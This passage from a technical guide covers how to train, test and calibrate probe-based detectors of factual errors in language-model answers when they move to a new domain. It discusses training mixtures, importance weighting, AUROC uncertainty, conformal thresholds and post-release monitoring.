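| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training a detector on the mixture of other tasks raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points over training it on TruthfulQA alone. The detector trained on the mixture also beat asking the model whether the answer was correct (64.8%) and using the answer's probability (60.9%). The mass-mean probe did even better on Mistral-7b, at 77.1%.

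The number of training tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800, a total of 410 examples instead of as many as 32,800. The method needs more than 410 labels, however, because choosing the attention heads uses another 100 examples per dataset. Stacey and colleagues likewise found that two or four times as much training data gave similar results, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more examples from a limited pool sometimes worsened transfer. A labelling budget is therefore better spent on new sources than on more examples from the same source.

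The figures may be too optimistic, because the wrong answers weren't the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues took wrong options from multiple-choice questions and, for most free-text datasets, had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false answers. A probe could then learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style instead of factual errors.

The gains in the last row of the table fit this suspicion. Adding examples from the test dataset to the training data raised logistic regression's score from 75.5% to 93.0% on the two sets of summaries, but only from 70.0% to 74.4% on the other six datasets. A fully fine-tuned model reached 96% and 99% on the summaries, which would be surprisingly high if it were judging facts.

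Azizian and colleagues concluded that a larger mixture of tasks doesn't help, but they used a stricter comparison. They compared a probe trained on six other datasets with one trained on the test dataset itself, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly compared a mixture with a single unrelated dataset. A mixture can outperform the unrelated dataset and still do worse than matched data, as in the simplified model with shared and domain-specific signals. The studies also differ in the number of datasets and in who wrote the wrong answers.

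### A small sample from the new domain

Azizian and colleagues' results show that when labels are plentiful, it is hard to find better training data than data from the deployment domain. Zhang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 questions from the test dataset worked better than training on 5,000 from two other datasets.

A mixture helps most when there are few labels from the new domain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, trained one detector on each of five source datasets and another on a small sample from a sixth. They combined the detectors' standardised scores $\psi_s(h)$ for a hidden state $h$ as

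$$f(h) = b + \sum_s w_s\,\psi_s(h)$$

where $b$ is a constant and the weights $w_s$ are non-negative and add up to 1. To set the weights, they split the small sample into three parts and scored each part with a version of the new detector trained on the other two. Without this step, the new detector would get too much weight, because it would be judged on its own training examples.

Combining source detectors, which were trained on other datasets, with a detector trained on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset raised average AUROC by 6.8% over the new detector alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.826. With 50 questions, the average over five models rose from 0.773 to 0.817. As the number of questions grew, the advantage shrank and the new detector received more weight. The source detectors' weights also differed between target datasets, so no fixed combination suited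 all of them.

These 25 questions required 375 labelled answers, because each question had three wordings and each wording had five answers. Labelling took little effort because the answers were compared automatically with reference answers, but it would take a lot of work if people had to grade them. All six datasets contain factual questions, and probes often transfer well between such datasets anyway.

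The benefit of combining sources also depends on the detector. For SinkProbe, which uses statistics of attention patterns, combining sources raised AUROC by only 1.6 points on average. For Llama, SinkProbe already scored 0.794 when trained on the 25 questions alone, which left less room for improvement.

A text classifier without access to the model's internals can need far more data. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one on HaluEval and got an F1 of 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.95 with the full 21,000.

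Another option is routing, in which a classifier identifies a question's domain and passes the answer to a detector trained for that domain. Li and colleagues' weights are similar, but they are set for a whole dataset rather than for each question. Direct tests of routing for factuality detectors are hard to find. Routing divides the labels among several detectors and sends some answers to the wrong one, so a single detector trained on a mixture seems the safer default when labels are scarce.

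### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled answers, of which 700 are about art, 200 about science and 100 about history. In deployment, the shares will be 10%, 20% and 70%. Importance weighting multiplies the training loss of each example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The weights are 1/7 for art, 1 for science and 7 for history. If $\ell(x)$ is the detector's expected loss on examples of type $x$, the weighted average over the training data equals the average loss in deployment:

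$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The correction makes the result noisier, because 100 history answers now carry 70% of the total weight. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{700\,(1/7)^2 + 200\,(1)^2 + 100\,(7)^2} \approx 196$$

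So the 1,000 weighted answers are worth about 196 unweighted ones. If the developer labelled another 100 history answers and recomputed the weights, the effective sample size would rise to about 375.

Weighting fails when a subject is absent from the training data. If the training data has no history answers, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero for history and the ratio is undefined. Reweighting the art and science answers doesn't add any history examples.

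A developer can weight each training example by the ratio of its likelihood in deployment to its likelihood in training. This ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to tell training examples from deployment examples. If the classifier gives an example a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment, the ratio is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$, multiplied by the number of training examples over the number of deployment examples. When the input is a hidden state with 4,096 values, the classifier may separate the two sets perfectly, even if their subjects overlap. Every training example then gets a weight near zero.

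Weighting also fails when the relation between features and correctness changes. If the 100 history answers are names and dates but the deployed assistant writes explanations, weighting by subject could give seven times as much influence to examples from which the detector learns the wrong relation.

Stacey and colleagues found signs of such a change in real data. They used training data to find the two directions in Llama's hidden states that best predicted correctness, then plotted TriviaQA answers along them. Right and wrong answers separated partly when the directions came from TriviaQA, less well when they came from a leave-one-out mixture, and hardly at all when they came from another task. Linear probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states contained the information, but directions found on other data did not capture it well.

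### A bound on error in the new domain

Ben-David and colleagues published a general bound in 2010 that separates these two problems. For a classifier $h$ trained on a source domain $S$ and used on a target domain $T$, it states that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in the source and target domains. The middle term measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. Any two classifiers of the same type, such as two linear probes, disagree at some rate in each domain, and half the divergence $d$ is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

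A detector's error in the new domain is at most its error in the old one, plus a penalty for unfamiliar inputs, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for having no single classifier that suits both domains. A subject missing from the training data tends to increase the first penalty, and a reversed relation between features and correctness increases $\lambda$.

The bound is of little help in choosing a dataset. A developer can estimate the middle term from unlabelled data, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain. The bound is also often too loose to be useful. With a source error of 10%, a half-divergence of 0.6 and a $\lambda$ of 0.05, it guarantees only that the error on the new domain will be at most 75%, when the actual error could be 12%. The candidate training set with the lower bound can therefore have the higher actual error. The bound also applies to the error rate at a fixed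 threshold, so it doesn't directly limit how much AUROC can fall.

A detector may fail to transfer even when $\lambda$ is small. Azizian and colleagues' probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the specialised probes, so a single linear probe can work on all seven. But training on only six datasets didn't produce such a probe. Labelled examples from the new domain help narrow down the many probes that fit the old data.

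### Cheap labels

Automatic grading can supply such examples if there are reference answers or a way to search for evidence. Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator check 50 of their search-based labels, and the annotator agreed with 84% of them (95% interval roughly 71% to 92%). They also inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The automatic grader found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

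False flags matter most when the model is usually right. If 10% of entities are wrong and these rates hold, the checker correctly flags 8.1% of all entities and incorrectly flags 14.2%, so only 36% of the flagged entities are actually wrong. If 30% of entities were wrong, 69% of the flagged entities would be.

Random labeling errors can partly cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors don't. If the checker labels obscure facts as false because it finds no web page about them, the probe will learn to rate obscure facts as less likely to be true.

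Self-consistency can be used to label training data without reference answers or search. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2024 to train a probe called PINOSE. Llama 2-7B generated new questions from a few written by people, then gave nine answers to each. The model judged whether each answer was consistent with each of the other eight, repeating every comparison seven times with different examples in the prompt. After a majority vote, an answer counted as true if it agreed with most of the others, and the researchers discarded unclear cases. This takes about 500 comparisons per question, but only while preparing the training data.

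PINOSE had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of questions, compared with about 0.77 for a method that samples and compares answers at test time. PINOSE took about 0.02 seconds per answer, while the sampling method took more than 2 seconds. Its lead over SAPLMA is less informative, because SAPLMA was trained on statements and PINOSE on answers to questions.

Generated questions can also replace questions from the new domain, but it took about 3,000 to 10,000 of them to outperform 1,000 questions from the test dataset.

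Self-consistency labels measure agreement, so they fail on errors that the model repeats. Suppose six of nine answers give the same wrong date and three give the right one. Each wrong answer agrees with five of the other eight and is labeled true, while each right answer disagrees with six and is labeled false, so all nine labels are wrong. A probe trained on such labels learns to classify the model's confident errors as true, when it might otherwise have caught them.

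*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also reduces the need for new labels. It used correct text from the new domain to fine-tune the model that supplies the hidden states, then retrained a probe on the existing labels. For Gemma-2-9B, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The probe was trained to detect statements that a given context doesn't support, so the gain may not carry over to questions answered from memory.

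### A collection plan for a history assistant

Suppose an open-weight model will answer history questions in paragraphs. The quantities below are rough starting points, and no experiment has shown them to be optimal.

| Material | Amount | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers to real users' history questions | 300 answers, about 3,000 claims | automatic checker, then a historian |
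| Long answers on many other subjects | about 12,000 claims | existing datasets |
| Answers to questions about historical myths | 50 answers | a historian |
| Further history answers, kept for testing | 200 answers | a historian |

The developer should first write down what counts as an error. Labelling claims is better than labelling only names and dates, which would miss many errors in history because an answer can falsely link real people and events. Historians also disagree about causes, so disputed interpretations need a separate label and should stay out of the training data.

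The questions should come from a pilot with real users, and the assistant should answer them with its final prompt and settings. All versions of the same question should go together into either the training set or the test set, so the detector can't score well by memorizing topics.

An automatic checker then labels the 3,000 claims. If 10% are wrong and the checker is as accurate as Obeso and colleagues', it will flag about 670 claims, of which about 240 are real errors. A historian can correct most of the bad labels by checking only the flagged claims, which would take about 22 hours at two minutes per claim. About 60 of the 2,330 unflagged claims, or 2.5%, would be errors that the checker missed.

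The questions about myths, such as whether Vikings wore horned helmets, need a historian's labels from the start. The model may repeat a myth every time, and a web search may find pages that support it, so labels based on either the model's consistency or a web search could be wrong.

For the other subjects, the developer can use published data, including the long answers that Obeso and colleagues released, and should take a few examples from each of many sources. The developer must run the deployed model on all these texts to get its own hidden states. If a dataset labels entities, the developer must convert those labels to claim labels.

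Strict importance weighting would give the other subjects a weight of zero, since the assistant will answer only history questions. Giving history half the total weight is a compromise that still lets the detector learn about errors in general from the other subjects. Each of the 3,000 history claims then gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the 12,000 others gets 0.625, for an effective sample size of 9,600. The true figure is smaller because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

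The developer can then train detectors on 75, 150 and 300 history answers, each time with and without the other subjects, and compare them by cross-validation on the history training data. If the score is still rising at 300, the developer should label more history answers next. If the other subjects no longer improve the score, the developer can leave them out.

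## How can a detector be tested before it is used in a new domain?

A developer should label a few hundred answers from the new domain, compare the detector with simple baselines on them, and only then set a threshold. A high score on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for this test, because a detector can score well on mixed data while barely separating right answers from wrong ones.

### A classifier that knows only the task

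Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in evaluations on RAGTruth. The dataset pools three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON data. Hallucinations are far more common in the business descriptions. The results for Llama 2 7B imply that 123 of its 150 test descriptions contain one, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries.

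The researchers built a naive classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and leaves 197 of the 224 sound responses unflagged (87.9%). For a yes/no score, AUROC is the average of these two rates, here 0.712.

| Detector | AUROC, all three tasks pooled |
|---|---|
| Naive classifier | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.714 |
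| ReDeEP, by token | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 |

ReDeEP estimates how much a model relies on the supplied text and how much on its stored knowledge. Its token-level version had an AUROC of 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, all lower than its AUROC when the tasks were pooled. The pooled score is higher because only 27% of the possible pairs of a hallucinated and a sound response come from the same task, so pooled AUROC depends mainly on how a detector ranks responses from different tasks against each other.

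Probes can easily tell which task a prompt comes from. A logistic regression on Llama 2's last layer identified the JSON prompts perfectly. Within each of the three tasks, a logistic regression trained to detect hallucinations scored between 0.64 and 0.69, better than ReDeEP each time, so it picked up some signal of hallucination that differences between tasks don't explain.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors trained on RAGTruth transferred poorly to SQuAD, with an overall AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55 for Llama 2 7B. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD reached 0.69. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its tuned settings also transferred poorly. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

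These near-random results may exaggerate the failure. For several classifiers, the reported AUROC equals the average recall over the two classes, including exactly 0.5 where the classifier flagged everything. This suggests that the researchers computed AUROC from yes/no decisions. If so, a misplaced threshold could make a useful ranking look random. SAPLMA's figures don't follow this pattern, yet it scored only 0.552 on SQuAD. Also, people labelled RAGTruth, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers.

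The paper's argument about pooled scores is convincing, but its conclusion that every detector it considered is no better than random out-of-distribution does not apply to probes in general. The probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.64 to 0.94 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend first defining precisely what counts as a hallucination. They then give five guidelines:

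1. Compare the detector with naive classifiers that use obvious features of the training set.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and evaluate it on another, even if it only has settings to tune.
4. Check that its verdicts respect logic, for example when a sentence is negated.
5. Try to locate the wrong part of the answer.

The first three apply to any deployment. The fourth matters most when someone claims that a detector tracks truth. The fifth is of little use when the detector is for short answers.

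### Length and the choice of grader

Answer length is another shortcut, since a longer response has more room for an unsupported claim. *Grounding Probes* checked for this by comparing its probes with length alone on RAGTruth's test set. The probes are logistic regressions on the hidden states of an "observer", a separate model that reads the source text, the question and the finished response. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone.

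To control for length, the researchers divided the responses into ten equal-sized groups by length and compared hallucinated responses only with sound ones from the same group. The AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's ranking. Pooling the three tasks had a larger effect, since the average AUROC within tasks was 0.859.

Length alone scored 0.712 on questions but only 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on business descriptions, so a developer should run the length check on each task separately.

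The labels can also create a length effect. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that AUROC is biased when the detector's scores and the grader's mistakes depend on the same property of the answer. Suppose a grader measures word overlap with a short reference answer and marks long correct answers as wrong. A detector that rates long answers as less likely to be correct will then get an inflated AUROC, because its scores match the grader's mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the detector's scores would only pull its AUROC towards 0.5.

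In tests on four datasets and four language models, scores based only on answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The model's labels also matched those of human annotators more closely than the word-overlap labels did.

The choice of grader can change a result drastically. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity for a Mistral model on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with a language model's labels. (The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, which divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.)

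### A new generator is not a new subject

*Grounding Probes* also tested probes on text from a model missing from their training data. RAGTruth contains responses by six models to the same prompts. The researchers removed one model's responses from training, and in the strictest version they also excluded all responses to the test prompts. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 that reflects variation between the six models. They conclude that a new generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

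This is useful for a developer who wants to check text from a closed model. It does not test transfer to a new subject, because the three tasks, the annotation rules and the observer that supplied the hidden states stayed the same, and the material was similar throughout. The paper makes no claim about specialised domains such as medicine, law or finance.

### A test procedure

1. **Hold out whole domains.** A random split puts questions on the same subject into both training and test data. In ProbeDrift, SAPLMA and Uhead, a small transformer that reads attention patterns, both had a PRR of 0.63 on Llama's short answers when trained on the test source. In the leave-one-out test, SAPLMA scored 0.46 and the two-layer version of Uhead scored 0.15.
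2. **Run the baselines on the same answers.** These should include MSP, answer length alone and, if the test data mix subjects or tasks, a classifier that knows only which one each answer belongs to. A probe trained on part of the new labels is another good comparison. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for a useful probe within a domain.
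3. **Report every cell.** Each training source and test domain needs its own AUROC, with the number of wrong and correct answers behind it. A mean of 0.70 could come from six domains near 0.70, or from five at 0.80 and one at 0.20.
4. **Keep the sign.** Flipping scores below 0.5, as Orgad and colleagues did, hides reversed rankings. Charts can hide them too. Stacey and colleagues draw negative PRR scores as zero in their summary chart, although their table shows values as low as −0.36.
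5. **Choose the detector by its scores on held-out domains.** Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets. Hidden states and attention patterns did best within a dataset, but some summaries of the output probabilities and of the spread of the hidden states lost less in a new one. Larger classifiers improved some weak inputs within a dataset and generally made transfer worse.

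A developer should not use the same answers from the deployment domain both to choose a detector and to compute its final score. If there are too few labeled answers for two separate sets, the developer can use cross-validation, keeping all answers to the same question in the same fold.

### How far a few labels can mislead

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. With $n_w$ wrong answers, $n_c$ correct ones and an AUROC of $\theta$, it is

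$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both rank as more suspect than a random correct one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one wrong answer ranks as more suspect than two correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

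For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $\theta^2$ is 0.64. With 50 wrong and 50 correct answers,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 49(0.0267) + 49(0.0711)}{2500}} = 0.0445$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or 0.80 ± 0.09. The detector's true AUROC could plausibly be 0.72 or 0.88.

| Wrong answers | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
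| 200 | 200 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.80 ± 0.17 |

The last two rows show what a random sample of 200 answers would give if 10% or 5% of them were wrong. These samples are less informative than 100 answers split evenly between right and wrong, because they contain so few wrong answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis of medical imaging, warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. The same problem arises when several claims come from one answer, or several answers respond to one question. A bootstrap avoids it by randomly resampling whole questions many times, recomputing the AUROC each time, and taking the range that covers 95% of the results.

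Comparing two detectors takes a lot of data. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, a developer needs 565 wrong and 565 correct answers per detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes that each detector is tested on a separate sample. Developers need fewer answers if they run both detectors on the same ones and bootstrap the difference.

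### From a ranking to a threshold

Even a detector that ranks answers equally well in both domains may need a new threshold. Take the earlier example of a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

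| Per 1,000 answers | 30% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Precision | 77% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 60 | 10 |

In the second domain, seven in ten flags would be false alarms. *Grounding Probes* gives a real example. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best probe's F1 was 0.763 on the whole test set but about 0.40 on the two generators that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses.

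A small labelled sample from deployment can correct the detector's probabilities. A common method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the log-odds of the detector's output $p$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

If only the error rate has changed, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is the log-odds of the new error rate minus the log-odds of the old one. If the error rate falls from 30% to 5%, $b$ is −2.10, and an output of 0.60 becomes 0.16. This recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as $a$ is positive. A clearly negative $a$ means that the detector ranks the new answers backwards, and the developer should find out why before using it.

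The sample also has to be large enough to measure the detector's performance at the chosen threshold. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* uses the usual standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. Estimating a catch rate of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 wrong answers. To find that many, a developer would have to label roughly 200 random answers if 30% are wrong, and more than 1,200 if 5% are. Precision takes less labeling to measure because it depends only on the flagged answers. At a precision of 30%, about 81 flagged answers give the same margin.

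### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a stated error rate. Suppose a developer wants to miss at most 10% of wrong answers and has 50 labelled wrong answers that were not used in training. The developer sorts them by suspicion score, takes the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, and flags every new answer with that score or higher.

If the next wrong answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps around the 50 known scores. Five of those gaps are below the threshold, so the detector has a 5/51 (9.8%) chance of missing it. This is true however good the detector is, but a bad detector needs a threshold so low that it flags most correct answers too.

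The 9.8% is an average over possible calibration samples. With a particular set of 50 wrong answers, the true miss rate will usually be between about 3% and 19%. A larger set narrows this range.

The argument also holds only if the old and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new subject breaks this condition. For example, a threshold set on history answers might miss 10% of errors in history but 40% in law. If half the errors in deployment are in law and half are in history, the overall miss rate is 25%.

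If the calibration set includes both subjects and differs from deployment only in their shares, importance weighting can restore the guarantee. The developer weights each calibration example by its subject's share in deployment divided by its share in the calibration set, then finds the threshold from the weighted scores. The developer must know these weights, and wrong law answers in deployment must have the same distribution of scores as those in the calibration set.

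*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a method that filters doubtful claims out of a response so that the rest meets a target level of factuality. When the method was calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on claims from Qwen3-4B, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scorers seemed robust to the change, but they had much lower power.

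*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses the case where the mix of subjects is unknown. In its hallucination test, the ordinary method caught roughly the target share of hallucinations on average, but that share varied more between mixes than it did with the paper's adaptive method. The formal guarantee for one of its algorithms assumes that a domain classifier's probabilities are accurate even within subgroups, which is hard to verify for a new subject.

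### Monitoring after release

The mix of questions will keep changing after release, so a developer needs to label a new sample of answers at regular intervals. The sample should cover each important subject and include unflagged answers, because any errors the detector misses will be among them.

Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers on a subject in a month and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 100 random flagged answers and find 60 errors, then check 200 random unflagged answers and find four. Scaled up to all 10,000 answers, this gives an estimated 600 errors caught and 180 missed, so 7.8% of answers are wrong and the detector catches 77% of the errors. The catch rate is a rough estimate because it relies on only four missed errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged answers runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the catch rate between 57% and 92%. Several months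 of data would narrow that range.

Detector scores are available for every answer without extra work, and a shift in their distribution is a good reason to label more answers, but it doesn't show why the scores changed. Suppose the detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers goes from flagging 17% of all answers to flagging 31%. The model may have got worse, with its error rate tripling from 10% to 30%. Or the error rate may still be 10%, and the detector may have got worse, now flagging 26% of correct answers because their subject is unfamiliar.

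Stable scores don't prove safety either. If the model starts making errors that the detector scores like correct answers, the distribution of scores may hardly change. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied errors that models make by relying on misleading correlations in their training data. For example, a model might guess a person's nationality from their surname. Models often made such errors with high confidence, and both confidence scores and probes had trouble detecting them.

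Developers should also retest a detector after technical changes. During the development of *Grounding Probes*, an accidental mismatch in numerical precision between training and use lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Developers should keep a fixed set of labelled answers and run the detector on it after every change to the model, the prompt or the serving software. Because the set is fixed, a drop in AUROC points to the system rather than to a change in users' questions.
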